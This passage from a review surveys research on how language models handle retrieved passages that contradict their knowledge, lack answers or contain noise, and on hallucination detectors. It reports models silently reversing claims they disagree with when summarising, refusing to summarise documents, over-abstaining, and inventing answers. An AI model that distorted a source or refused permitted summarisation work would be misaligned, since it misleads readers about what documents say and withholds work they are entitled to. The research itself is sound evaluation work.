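No model has learned anything about the Zogloxians, so memory can't supply the answer or contradict it. The score on this version is a baseline for reading ability. A lower score on the contradicting version measures the effect of the conflict, and a higher score on the supported version may mean that memory helped.

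All the models scored close to 100 on the supported version and only slightly lower on the imaginary one. On the contradicting version, GPT-3.5 fell below 70, as did GPT-4 with one of its two prompts. These models could read the sentences, so the conflict must have caused most of the errors. Because such a score can depend on the prompt, it isn't safe to treat it as a fixed property of a model.

The passages in that comparison were single plain sentences. Basmov and colleagues then made the sentences negative or hypothetical, as in "If Zorg were a stew". The correct response to "What is Zorg?" is then to abstain, since the sentence doesn't say what Zorg is. Models handled negation well but often answered when the sentence was hypothetical. Hypothetical wording also made some models answer from memory, even though they had seemed unaffected by conflict in plain sentences. A baseline from easy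 passages may therefore not hold for harder ones.

Using made-up names can also affect the result. GPT-3.5 did worse with obscure names in McKenna and colleagues' entailment tests. If unfamiliar names by themselves make a passage harder to read, the version with made-up names will understate the model's reading ability, and the conflict will appear to do less damage than it does.

### Contextual-knowledge scores

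Long answers usually draw on both the passage and memory. In *Lost-in-the-Later*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025) split a response into short factual sentences and use an NLI model to decide which ones the context entails. The contextual-knowledge score is the percentage entailed, and the parametric-knowledge score is the remainder. Despite their names, these scores are calculated in the same way as an adherence score and don't trace where a sentence came from. "Berlin is the capital of Germany" counts as contextual knowledge if the context says so, even if the model never used the context. An invented detail counts as parametric knowledge, although the model never learned it. Tao and colleagues acknowledge this and call their definition behavioural.

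The score is more informative when the tester changes the context. Tao and colleagues gave six models 20 sentences on each of 20 topics, asked them to write about each topic, and repeated the test after swapping names in every sentence to make it false. GPT-4o's score fell from 72.1 to 69.4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 76.3 to 65.0. The other four models' scores fell by 2 to 10 points. Some of the matches with the true sentences could have come from memory, but matches with the false ones are much less likely to, so most of the remaining score probably reflects use of the context.

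A second score measures how much of the response each part of the context entails. Models used the beginning of the context most and the end least, even when the researchers shuffled the sentences. In a conflict test, a model may therefore fail to use a false sentence because it is near the end of the context, not because the model is relying on memory instead.

### Detectors that read internal activations

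Some researchers try to identify an answer's source from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while generating the answer. Most language models are a stack of layers, each with attention heads, which bring in information from earlier text, and a feed-forward part, which seems to store much of what the model learned in training.

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) scores each attention head and feed-forward part of a model. An attention head's score measures how similar the internal representation of the token being written is to those of the 10% of context tokens that the head weights most. A feed-forward part's score measures how much it changes the model's prediction of the next token. High feed-forward scores and low attention scores suggest that the model is drawing on memory. In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had a higher average score on faithful responses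 than on hallucinated ones. Disturbing selected heads and amplifying selected feed-forward parts also disrupted the model's predictions more than doing the same to others.

Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, object that ReDeEP's user has to choose the right heads and layers again for each model and dataset. Their own method runs the model once with the retrieved documents and once with random ones, and treats a large change in its predictions as a sign that it is using the context. To estimate the use of memory, they check how late in the stack the model settles on its next token. The hallucination score for each token is

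$$H = \lambda I - (1-\lambda)E$$

where $E$ is the estimated use of the context, $I$ is the estimated use of memory, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. They checked that $I$ was higher without documents than with them, as it should be. That comparison covers tens of thousands of tokens, so it shows that the score is right on average, not that it is reliable for a single answer.

Yeh and colleagues compared the methods on two sets of RAG responses with labelled hallucinations. The figures are AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a hallucinated response above a faithful one, where 0.5 is chance:

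| Model | ReDeEP, RAGTruth | LUMINA, RAGTruth | ReDeEP, HalluRAG | LUMINA, HalluRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

LUMINA's advantage is small on RAGTruth and large on HalluRAG. Both methods assume that the retrieved documents are accurate, so these results don't show how well the methods would work on altered passages.

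These methods also need access that companies rarely give to their closed models. ReDeEP uses attention weights and internal states, and LUMINA uses internal states and full output probabilities. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) avoids this by having a second, open model read the context, question and finished response. A simple classifier trained on the second model's activations then predicts whether the response contains unsupported content. One classifier worked on responses from six models, including GPT-4.

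This solves the access problem, but the detector can't tell whether the answer came from the document or from memory. If one model wrote "Berlin" from memory and another copied it from the document, the model reading their answers would process the same text, and the classifier would return the same score. LUMINA has the same limitation when its users run it on a different model from the one that wrote the answer, as Yeh and colleagues also tried. Such detectors can still judge whether the context supports an answer.

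### How well detectors carry over between datasets

Rathmayr and colleagues trained their classifier on 15,090 RAGTruth responses. On other RAGTruth responses, it reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89, depending on which model processed them. On HaluEval, a different dataset, it scored 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 for dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries. RAGTruth contains summaries but no dialogue, so training a detector on a task doesn't guarantee that it will perform as well on the same task in another dataset.

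The strong question-answering result also deserves some caution. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found that a crude comparison of the answer texts, with no access to any model, reached 0.98 on HaluEval. They report that all 22 detection methods they tested scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, although their results table also lists a 0.39 and a 0.78. A classifier they trained on another dataset, HaluBench, scored 0.80 on that dataset and 0.52 on RAGTruth.

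Those near-chance scores are far below the 0.88 that Rathmayr and colleagues obtained. The amount of training data may explain much of the difference, since Hussain and Kantarcioglu used only 500 RAGTruth responses and kept a fifth of them for testing. Their results are stronger evidence that these detectors fail when trained on little data than that they cannot work on RAGTruth.

Detecting a conflict is a separate task. Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio (2025), in *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers on Llama 3 8B's activations to recognize when a passage contradicted the model's knowledge. The best were right about 80% of the time on NQ-Swap, but all were close to chance at detecting hallucinations in other datasets. A hallucination classifier trained on a different model, Falcon 7B, also failed to detect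 conflicts, scoring 0.52. In the hallucination tests, however, Llama saw only a question and an answer written by another model, with no passage, so the experiment doesn't show whether a conflict classifier could predict which source a model will use.

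## What models do when a passage contradicts them

Estimates of how often models follow a false passage vary widely. Some studies describe models as answering from memory despite the passage, others as accepting almost anything in the prompt. The same model can score below 50% on one test and above 95% on another. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the tests require models to do.

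### Early findings, 2021 to 2024

Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that question-answering models tended to give the answer they had learned in training, even after a program had replaced it with a different one in the passage. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), summarizing this result in *Task Matters*, write that it was especially common when the entities were familiar.

*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) seemed to find the opposite. The study used a language model to write its false passages, so they read as coherent evidence, unlike a text with one name changed. Models often gave up their own answers when given these passages. They kept their answers more often when the prompt also contained evidence supporting those answers, which may be why later papers cite the study for both conclusions.

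*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) found that the higher the probability a model gave to its closed-book answer, the less likely it was to adopt a wrong answer from the passage. Models were also less likely to adopt values that were further from the truth.

Ming and colleagues then tested 18 chat models on their false science passages, such as the one about magnetic wood. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without a passage, but gave the false passage's answer to only 47.5%, while people gave it to 95% of a sample. The first GPT-4o figure measures knowledge and the second measures faithfulness, so the gap doesn't mean that the passage made the model less able. For some of the other 52.5%, GPT-4o may have chosen a third option instead of the true answer. Larger models were not reliably more faithful, and adding some randomness to the choice of words helped only slightly.

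All 18 models date from September 2024 or earlier. The best evidence on newer ones comes from tests with other questions and other instructions.

### The same facts in five tasks

Most early studies used one task, answering a question from a passage. Sun and colleagues kept the facts fixed and changed the task. They started with questions from existing datasets that had at least two acceptable answers. They asked each model several times whether each answer was correct, with different wording each time. They kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other.

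Each question was then paired with passages that differed in how well they fit the model's belief. For example, if a model believes a boulder made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, an agreeing passage supports that explanation, a plausible contradiction attributes the grooves to Mars's gravity, and an implausible one attributes them to a dance party. The plausible contradictions came from the original datasets, and GPT-4o wrote the implausible ones.

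The models used these passages in five tasks:

- **Copying:** find the sentence in the passage that answers the question.
- **Context only:** answer strictly from the passage.
- **Memory only:** ignore the passage and answer from belief.
- **Combined:** read a contradicting passage and give both its answer and the remembered one.
- **RAG:** read one agreeing and one contradicting passage and report both answers.

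Copying was the only task that conflict barely affected, and some models copied implausible sentences slightly better than ordinary ones. The other four tasks were multiple choice with four options. The table gives the percentage of questions the open models answered correctly on two of them. In the memory-only task, answering "correctly" means choosing the answer the model had accepted beforehand, whether or not it is true.

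| Model | Context only: agreeing | Context only: plausible | Context only: implausible | Memory only: agreeing | Memory only: plausible | Memory only: implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 | 82.8 | 48.5 | 62.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 38.2 | 62.6 | 18.4 | 51.4 |
| OLMo2-13B | 25.9 | 16.0 | 4.8 | 57.5 | 31.6 | 50.4 |
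| OLMo2-7B | 56.8 | 48.9 | 55.1 | 55.7 | 11.9 | 31.2 |

GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, behaved similarly. On the context-only task, it scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with agreeing ones. On the memory-only task, it scored 89.2% with agreeing passages, 33.7% with plausible contradictions and 71.8% with implausible ones.

The models therefore drifted back to memory when told to use only the passage, and towards the passage when told to ignore it. A single score for how strongly models hold to their own answers would hide the fact that they err in both directions. For Qwen2.5-14B, the instruction may have made little difference. The model gave the plausible passage's answer 70.2% of the time when told to follow the passage. When told to ignore the passage, it abandoned its own answer 74.3% of the time, probably often for the passage's.

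In Sun and colleagues' full results, Qwen2.5-14B lost 46 points on the context-only task and Qwen2.5-7B lost 36, although they describe GPT-5.2's 31-point loss as the largest of any model. Comparisons between models are rough because each model had its own set of questions, with 7,250 for GPT-5.2 and only 177 for OLMo2-7B. Many of the facts are obscure, such as the most common occupation in the Indian village of Kodimunai. A model can consistently accept one answer with low confidence, which would make it easier for a plausible passage to change its answer.

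Two follow-up checks support the main results less than the paper suggests. The first repeated the tasks with weaker and stronger wording of the instructions. Mistral-7B showed the original pattern on the memory-only task but reversed it on the context-only task, where it did better with plausible contradictions (54% to 58%) than with agreeing passages (44% to 46%). The paper nonetheless reports that the pattern held. The second check kept only questions that a model answered correctly with an agreeing passage. On the memory-only task, all three models then did better with plausible contradictions than with implausible ones, which also reverses the main result. The task still seems to matter, but the exact sizes of these effects look unreliable.

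### Summaries of claims that models reject

A question such as "What made the grooves on Phobos?" can be read as being about the world rather than about the passage supplied with it. A request to summarize a document is much less ambiguous. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether models would accurately summarize claims they disagreed with.

They wrote 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair use the same template, about 264 words long, which presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study involving many institutions. Only the claim changes. One version says that the Earth orbits the Sun, for example, and the other says that the Sun orbits the Earth. The model has to summarize the document in one sentence. A summary counts as faithful if it reports the claim at full strength, with or without a clearly separate note that the claim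 may be wrong. Their main measure is the difference between the two versions:

$$\text{gap} = \text{faithful}_{\text{confirming}} - \text{faithful}_{\text{opposing}}$$

where each term is the percentage of summaries that are faithful, for documents that confirm or oppose what models believe. A gap of zero means that the model reports both kinds equally well. This design is stronger than a test with only false documents, because it shows how well the model summarizes the same text when there is no conflict.

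An LLM judge graded the summaries. On 100 of them, its faithfulness verdicts all matched the majority view of five human annotators.

| Model | Faithful, confirming (%) | Faithful, opposing (%) | Gap: harmful claims | Gap: wrong facts and maths | Gap: contested claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0 | 66.7 | 58.0 | 32.7 | -0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.7 | 69.6 | 44.3 | 29.9 | 0.3 |
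| GPT-4o | 99.1 | 78.6 | 39.6 | 15.7 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0 | 83.2 | 29.5 | 13.7 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1 | 89.9 | 12.7 | 12.5 | -3.9 |

The "harmful" group consists mostly of stereotypes about groups of people, along with health and scientific misinformation. The "contested" group contains political, moral and open scientific questions. All 22 models and training checkpoints had an overall gap, and within a model family it was usually larger for the bigger models. But DeepSeek-V3 is much larger than Llama 3.1 70B and has a smaller gap, so size alone doesn't explain the gap.

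Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the largest overall gap in the table, but most of its failures were not the silent changes to a source that the paper studies. It refused in 19.4% of its responses to opposing documents, and these refusals were more than half of its failures. On wrong facts and mathematics, it reported the claim and then added a correction in 23.4% of its responses. It reversed a harmful claim without any signal only 1.3% of the time.

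The failures were also concentrated in certain subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully reported 87.5% of the health and scientific misinformation, 64.3% of the false mathematics and 25.2% of the stereotypes. The difference is probably because the model tends to avoid repeating prejudice. Strength of belief can't explain it, since the model's belief that the Earth isn't flat is presumably as firm as its rejection of a stereotype.

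Other models changed claims silently. A 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model, reversed 46.9% of the harmful claims, so a reader would believe the opposite of what the document said. GPT-4o reversed 14.5%. The gap measure counts these reversals and Claude's refusals as equally unfaithful, although a reader can easily notice a refusal.

Asking models to reason before they summarized often made things worse. Llama 3.1 70B's gap grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarized only 10.3% of opposing documents and 42.4% of confirming ones, often because it treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment. This was partly justified, since all of the documents were invented and built from templates, but it limits the test because models may treat real documents this way less often.

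Zahraei and colleagues also tested seven models on 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. The models summarized 37% to 46% of the posts unfaithfully, mostly by weakening the claim and almost never by reversing it. The test didn't include a version of each post that agreed with what the models knew, so these figures don't show how much of the weakening came from the conflict. Summarizing an informal post by writing that it "claims" something may also be reasonable.

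### Whether alignment training is the cause

Zahraei and colleagues attribute the gap to alignment training, the later stages that teach a model to be helpful and avoid harm. Their evidence comes from open models whose developers released intermediate versions.

Tulu 3 first learns from example responses (supervised fine-tuning) and then from pairs in which one response is marked as better (direct preference optimization, or DPO). In the 8-billion-parameter version, the gap was 6.3 points after supervised fine-tuning and 26.1 after DPO. In the 70-billion-parameter version, it grew from 4.2 to 31.2. The gap roughly doubled during DPO in two sizes of OLMo 3, another open model. A final stage of reinforcement learning changed it only a little.

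This is good evidence that the gap grows during preference training, but it doesn't identify which part of the training data is responsible. The researchers therefore trained their own models from Llama 3.1 8B, with and without the examples that an LLM judge had classified as safety-related. They replaced the removed examples with repeats of others to keep the amount of training the same. The table gives the gap in points:

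| Training | Harmful claims | Wrong facts and maths | Contested claims | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all data | 17.1 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 9.7 |
| Fine-tuning, no safety data | 14.9 | 10.3 | -0.5 | 8.7 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO, all data | 40.4 | 20.8 | -0.9 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO, no safety data | 32.9 | 25.0 | 0.2 | 20.2 |

The experiment suggests that safety training contributes less to unfaithfulness on harmful claims than the paper implies by calling it "a primary driver." With the safety data removed, the gap on harmful claims after both stages was 7.5 points smaller, a reduction of less than a fifth, and the gap on facts and mathematics was larger. The overall gap still more than doubled during DPO without any of that data. Unless the judge missed many of the safety examples, something else in the preference data must cause most of that increase. One possible cause is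 that the people or models that choose the better response tend to prefer true statements.

The reward model that Tulu 3's developers released offers some support for this idea. A reward model scores responses according to the preferences it learned from. Zahraei and colleagues gave this one pairs of faithful and unfaithful responses built from templates. It scored the faithful response higher in 97.4% of pairs about contested claims, 78.6% of pairs about harmful claims, and only 23.1% of pairs about wrong facts. A second comparison, which used responses written by models, found no significant preference either way for harmful claims.

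Changing the preference data also reduced the gap, from 21.6 to 10.7 points. The researchers repeated the DPO stage on 1,119 pairs in which the better response was a faithful summary of an opposing document. They did not test whether the retrained model had become less safe or less capable.

These experiments are strong evidence that preference training increases the gap in these open models, and weaker evidence that safety examples are the main reason. Zahraei and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated the effect of the DPO algorithm from the effect of its data. None of the experiments involved Claude, whose intermediate versions are not public. Its many refusals are consistent with safety training, but the cause of its other failures is unknown.

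### Questions that need both the passage and memory

Sometimes a model has to accept a false statement and still use what it knows. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer "Italy", the model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. It would answer "France" if it relied only on memory, and it could not answer if it used only the prompt.

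Their main test uses causes and effects. Suppose that a model knows that $X_0$ causes $X_1$, and that $Y_1$ causes $Y_2$. The prompt changes the first link:

$$X_0 \to Y_1 \ \text{(from the prompt)}, \qquad Y_1 \to Y_2 \ \text{(from memory)}$$

The model should conclude that $X_0$ causes $Y_2$. They tested GPT-4o, with and without written reasoning, and GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode, using yes-or-no questions on which guessing would score 50%. The prompt's statement had one of four relationships to what the model knew:

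| Statement in the prompt | Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees: excessive rain causes flooding | Does excessive rain damage infrastructure? | 90% to 100% |
| Adds: excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | 60% to 75% |
| Contradicts: excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? | Near 50% |
| Irrelevant: fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain cause flooding? | High, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 |

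Yamin and colleagues report that responses moved back and forth between remembered facts and those in the prompt, so a score near 50% doesn't prove that the models simply fell back on memory. Some of the questions also have arguable answers. A model could accept that rain expands deserts and still reason that too much water kills a cactus. The Timmy question is similarly ambiguous, but accuracy on questions of that kind was higher, so ambiguity probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

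Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples with written reasoning raised its accuracy to about 90% when the prompt added a new fact, but helped only slightly when the prompt contradicted a known one. In small models trained from scratch, fine-tuning on questions like these often damaged their stored knowledge. This is a problem for developers who want to fix context-memory conflict by training models to trust the prompt, because a model answering such questions must keep most of its knowledge while changing one part of it.

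### Attributing the passage to a speaker

Small changes to the wording of a prompt can greatly change how often a model follows a false passage. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, presented each passage as something that a man named Bob had said, and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion". They compared this with more direct wording on altered passages from Natural Questions, using only questions that the model could answer correctly from memory. The figures are memorization ratios, in percent, so lower means more faithful:

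| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Passage and question only | 35.2 | 44.6 |
| Question ends "based on the given text" | 16.6 | 26.4 |
| Instruction to use the passage | 17.7 | 20.2 |
| "Bob said" | 11.0 | 16.4 |
| "Bob said" and instruction | 9.1 | 15.1 |
| "Bob said", instruction and examples with altered passages | 3.0 | 5.2 |

Adding worked examples with ordinary, accurate passages to the plain prompt raised GPT-3.5's ratio from 35.2% to 53.3%. In those examples, the passage and memory usually agree, so the model can't learn from them which to follow when the two conflict. Examples with altered passages lowered the ratio to 7.0%, even without any mention of Bob.

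Zhou and colleagues attribute the effect of "Bob said" to attention, because people can answer a factual question from memory but have to listen to Bob to find out what he thinks. The new wording also changes the correct answer, which is a simpler explanation. If Bob has just read out the altered leaflet and someone asks when he thinks the *Titanic* sank, "1915" is correct even though the ship did not sink that year, so the model no longer has to choose between being faithful to the leaflet and being right.

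Both models are now very old, and the method worked less well on a second task, which asked how two people or organizations in a text were related. On that task, "Bob said" lowered GPT-3.5's ratio only from 22.5% to 20.5%.

### Why the studies disagree

**Plausibility** has a clear effect in some tests but not in others. On the memory-only task in *Task Matters*, plausible contradictions drew all six models away from their own beliefs more easily than implausible ones did. On the context-only task, three of the five open models in the table followed plausible passages more often than implausible ones, and two followed them less often. Adding an explanation to a plausible passage usually made models follow it more, which fits the finding that models accept coherent evidence. But Sun and colleagues also repeated the original passage until it was about as long as the version with the explanation,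 and this worked at least as well on the context-only task. Some of the persuasiveness of long, well-argued passages may therefore come from how often they state the answer.

**Familiarity** has more consistent support. Models in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* had almost no gap on contested claims, on which they held no firm belief. The passages that GPT-4o rewrote for Ming and colleagues' inconsistent task often concern details that no model would know. Most models did at least as well on these passages, when given them alone, as on the originals. Command R scored 88% on them, compared with 81% on the originals. GPT-4o also wrote the false science passages, which caused large failures, so its authorship alone doesn't make a passage difficult. Familiarity may also explain why GPT-5.2 nearly always followed Windisch's altered trial abstracts, since it probably seldom knew the real results.

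**The task** changes both what models do and what counts as an error. A model that follows a plausible false passage gets full marks if the task is to answer from the passage alone, and none if the task is to answer from memory alone. Conflict hardly affected copying in *Task Matters*, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had its largest gap, 45.4 points, when Zahraei and colleagues asked it to extract a document's conclusion in the document's own words. The subject matter probably explains the difference, because *Task Matters* has few passages that a model is likely to avoid repeating.

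The effect of **answer format** is harder to assess. Multiple-choice tests include the model's remembered answer among the options, even when the passage never mentions it. This could matter because, according to Sun and colleagues, Kortukov and colleagues (2024) found that models were more likely to keep a wrong answer if it appeared anywhere in the context. None of these studies reports how models score on the same conflicts with and without options. Zahraei and colleagues compared summaries with one-sentence answers to a question about the document's conclusion. DeepSeek-V3's gap fell from 15.8 to 4.4 points, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 7.2 to 19.8. The question prompt also told models to report only what the document said, so the instruction changed along with the format.

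Instructions often make models more faithful to the passage, but by very different amounts. When Zahraei and colleagues told models to report only what the document stated and add no judgment of their own, GPT-4o's faithfulness on opposing documents rose from 78.6% to 96.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 66.7% to 75.5%, with a larger gain on mathematics (64.3% to 91.3%) than on stereotypes (25.2% to 39.7%). Gemma 3 12B's fell from 86.7% to 80.1%. Before the instruction, it had often reported a claim accurately and added a separate warning. Those answers counted as faithful, but the instruction forbade the warning.

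Together, these factors can make a large difference to GPT-4o's faithfulness. When Ming and colleagues told it to use only the information in the context, it gave the passage's answer 47.5% of the time. With a similar instruction from Zahraei and colleagues, it faithfully summarized 96.2% of documents containing wrong facts. The documents and formats differ, and the second figure covers only 52 documents. But the most important difference may be the one behind the "Bob said" wording. "Why does a tree branch float?" is a question about the world, even with an instruction to use the passage, while a request for a summary is only about what the document says.

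## Missing, noisy and mutually contradictory evidence

Retrieval can also go wrong without producing a false passage. The retrieved text may lack the answer, surround it with irrelevant material, or contain two answers that contradict each other. Suppose someone asks when the *Titanic* sank and tells the model to answer only from the retrieved text:

| Retrieved text | Correct response | Usual score |
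|---|---|---|
| A leaflet about the ship that gives no year | Abstain | Share of such questions on which the model abstains |
| A leaflet that gives 1912, with four pages about other ships | 1912 | Accuracy, compared with accuracy without the extra pages |
| One leaflet that gives 1912 and one that gives 1915 | Report both dates and say that the leaflets disagree | Share of such questions on which the model reports the disagreement |

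The instruction matters most in the first case. Without it, a model that knows the date could reasonably answer from memory.

### When the answer is missing

For *FaithEval*'s unanswerable task, Ming and colleagues removed the evidence for the answer from each passage. One passage describes how people in Dallas commuted in 2015, but the question is whether carpooling or transit was more popular in 2009. The prompt includes an instruction to answer "unknown" if the context has no answer. Strict scoring accepts only that word, while looser scoring also accepts phrases with the same meaning. For strong models such as GPT-4o, the two scores differed by less than one point.

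In a 2024 test, all 18 models scored lower when the answer was missing from the passage than they did on the original passages, by 13.6 to 68.4 points. Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, scored 75.8% on the originals, close to the best score of 80.1%, but only 7.4% when the answer was missing. Asking models to explain their reasoning helped, but the best score was 71.8%.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game *Minecraft*. The models could use both memory and documents from the game's wiki as it stood in March 2025. The wiki contained answers to 700 of the questions. The other 300 were about features that it documented only later, so a model with no later knowledge should abstain.

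One of these questions is how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the older pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour. Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was not a recognized item and would therefore provide 0 points. Llama 3.3 70B, which had no documents for this question, invented a figure of 8.

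Thakur and colleagues call Qwen's error a premise denial and count it as a failure to abstain, though it may look cautious. An item's absence from an old wiki doesn't show that the item doesn't exist.

Compared with no retrieval, retrieving five passages raised the rate of correct abstention in 38 of 40 combinations of model and thinking setting. Letting the model request up to two more rounds of retrieval lowered that rate in 30 of the 40, while average accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Larger models answered more accurately, but neither larger nor newer models were significantly better at abstaining. The finding for newer models changed when the researchers counted premise denials as abstentions.

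A model can abstain too often, so *DeclineCraft* also measures how many answerable questions a model attempts. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) calls this error over-abstention and reports an average rate of 12% for Qwen3-235B in its thinking mode. Smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B tended to over-abstain more.

### Irrelevant documents

*Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is an influential early test of noise. Its benchmark, RGB, has English and Chinese questions about then-recent news, so that models would be unlikely to know the answers. Each question comes with five documents. A noisy document covers a related topic but lacks the answer, such as a report on the 2021 Nobel Prize in Literature when the question is about the 2022 prize. A response counts as correct if it contains the exact answer.

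ChatGPT's accuracy in English fell from 96.3% with no noisy documents to 90.0% with three and 76.0% with four. But the total number of documents stayed at five, so each noisy document replaced one that contained the answer. Some of the drop to 76.0% may come from the answer appearing in one document instead of five.

The reported errors suggest that wrong answers closely resembling the right one are a particular problem. When asked for Tesla's revenue in the first quarter of 2022, a small model called ChatGLM2-6B gave the company's automotive revenue, $16.86 billion, instead of its total revenue, $18.76 billion. It also gave a rumoured name for Apple's headset, although another document contained the real one.

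When all five documents were noisy, the prompt told the model to reply with a specific sentence saying that it could not answer. ChatGPT wrote that exact sentence for 24.7% of the English questions. A second check, with ChatGPT as the grader, found some form of refusal in 45.0% of its responses, the highest rate among the six models. Unlike in *FaithEval*, exact matching missed many abstentions, perhaps because a whole sentence is harder to reproduce than the single word "unknown".

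These models are now very old, but noise can still cause large errors in much stronger ones. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with random documents and with "hard negatives", which are distractors that resemble relevant material. On MultihopRAG, whose questions require information from several documents, the model scored 84.0 without distractors, 81.0 with random documents and 33.0 with hard negatives. On another retrieval test, SealQA, hard negatives lowered its score only from 65.6 to 64.0. A single figure for robustness to noise is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the noise and the task.

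### False documents in RGB

RGB also tests models on false documents. Chen and colleagues chose facts that ChatGPT already knew and edited the documents to contradict them. The prompt warns that documents may contain errors. If the model finds one, it should write "There are factual errors in the provided documents" and give the correct answer. This is the opposite of *FaithEval*'s counterfactual task, where the correct response is the passage's false answer.

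ChatGPT answered 89% of the English questions correctly without documents and 9% with the false documents. It reported an error in only 8% of cases as measured by exact matching, or 7% when ChatGPT graded the responses. It corrected 57.14% of the errors it detected (the error correction rate).

The 57.14% correction rate probably represents four corrections out of seven, since the test has 100 English questions and a 7% detection rate means seven detections. The two Chinese correction rates, 33.33% and 25.00%, likewise match one out of three and one out of four. These samples are far too small to show how well models correct errors once they notice them. The low detection rate is much better evidence because it covers all 100 questions.

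Chen and colleagues point out that RAG isn't designed to correct errors in the documents it retrieves, since it is built on the assumption that the model lacks the needed knowledge. They still consider the problem important because there is so much false information online.

### Passages that contradict each other

For *FaithEval*'s inconsistent task, Ming and colleagues joined an original passage to a rewritten one that supports a different answer. The prompt tells the model to answer "conflict" if the context has conflicting information or multiple answers. Results in 2024 varied widely between model families, with the GPT-4 family averaging 89.35% and Microsoft's Phi-3 family averaging 5.8%.

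More recent models have nearly solved this task. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker et al., 2026), a report on models developed at Thomson Reuters, gives scores of 99.3% for the open model Qwen3.5-397B and 96.9% for the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B. The task no longer separates strong models, but it's an easy version of the problem because the prompt mentions that there may be a conflict and supplies the word to use.

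*WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) uses real contradictions that Wikipedia's editors had flagged. Each of its 253 items has a question and two passages that give different answers. In one, the passages disagree about whether two or three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse. The contradiction is implicit in 36% of the items. One of these asks how many people survived the sinking of the *Lusitania*, and a reader must subtract 1,195 from 1,959 to see that the second passage disagrees with the first.

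A response is correct only if it gives both answers, makes the contradiction clear and does not favour either side. The researchers graded responses to 48 items themselves. The table gives the percentage correct for two of the five models:

| What the model received | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Both passages and the question | 6.3 | 10.4 |
| The same, with an instruction to consider conflicts | 10.4 | 43.8 |
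| Both passages, and a request to find any contradiction | About 88 | 77 |
| Two passages edited to agree, and the same request | 44 | 48 |

The first three rows show that GPT-4 could usually find a contradiction when asked to, but rarely reported one properly while answering a question. The scoring rule exaggerates this gap. A response that gives both answers and explains why one is more likely to be right counts as only "partially correct", although the reader still learns about the disagreement. The instruction raised Llama's score from 13.3% to 60.0% on explicit contradictions, but only from 5.9% to 17.6% on implicit ones.

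### False alarms on normal passages

The last row of that table shows a different problem. Hou and colleagues edited the passages to remove the contradictions, then asked the models to look for contradictions. GPT-4 invented a conflict in 56% of cases and recognized that the passages agreed in only the other 44%.

Such errors would make warnings unreliable. Suppose the retrieved text is contradictory for a quarter of questions, roughly the rate Setiawan cites. Out of 100 questions, GPT-4 would correctly report 22 of the 25 contradictions and wrongly report contradictions in 42 of the other 75, so about two thirds of its warnings would be false.

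Ming and colleagues found a smaller drop in accuracy when they added *FaithEval*'s conflict instruction to questions with normal passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average fell from 0.90 to 0.85, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.85 to 0.83. Accuracy didn't fall on every dataset, although the paper describes the drop as consistent. Claude lost 10 points on one of the ten source datasets and gained two on another, and GPT-4o gained two points on two of them.

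They attribute the drop to sycophancy, a tendency to go along with what the user seems to expect. Models may also have taken the instruction literally. It covers "multiple answers" as well as conflicting information, and an ordinary passage can mention two dates or names that both look like answers. Either way, the instruction helps models detect conflicts but makes them less accurate when there are none.

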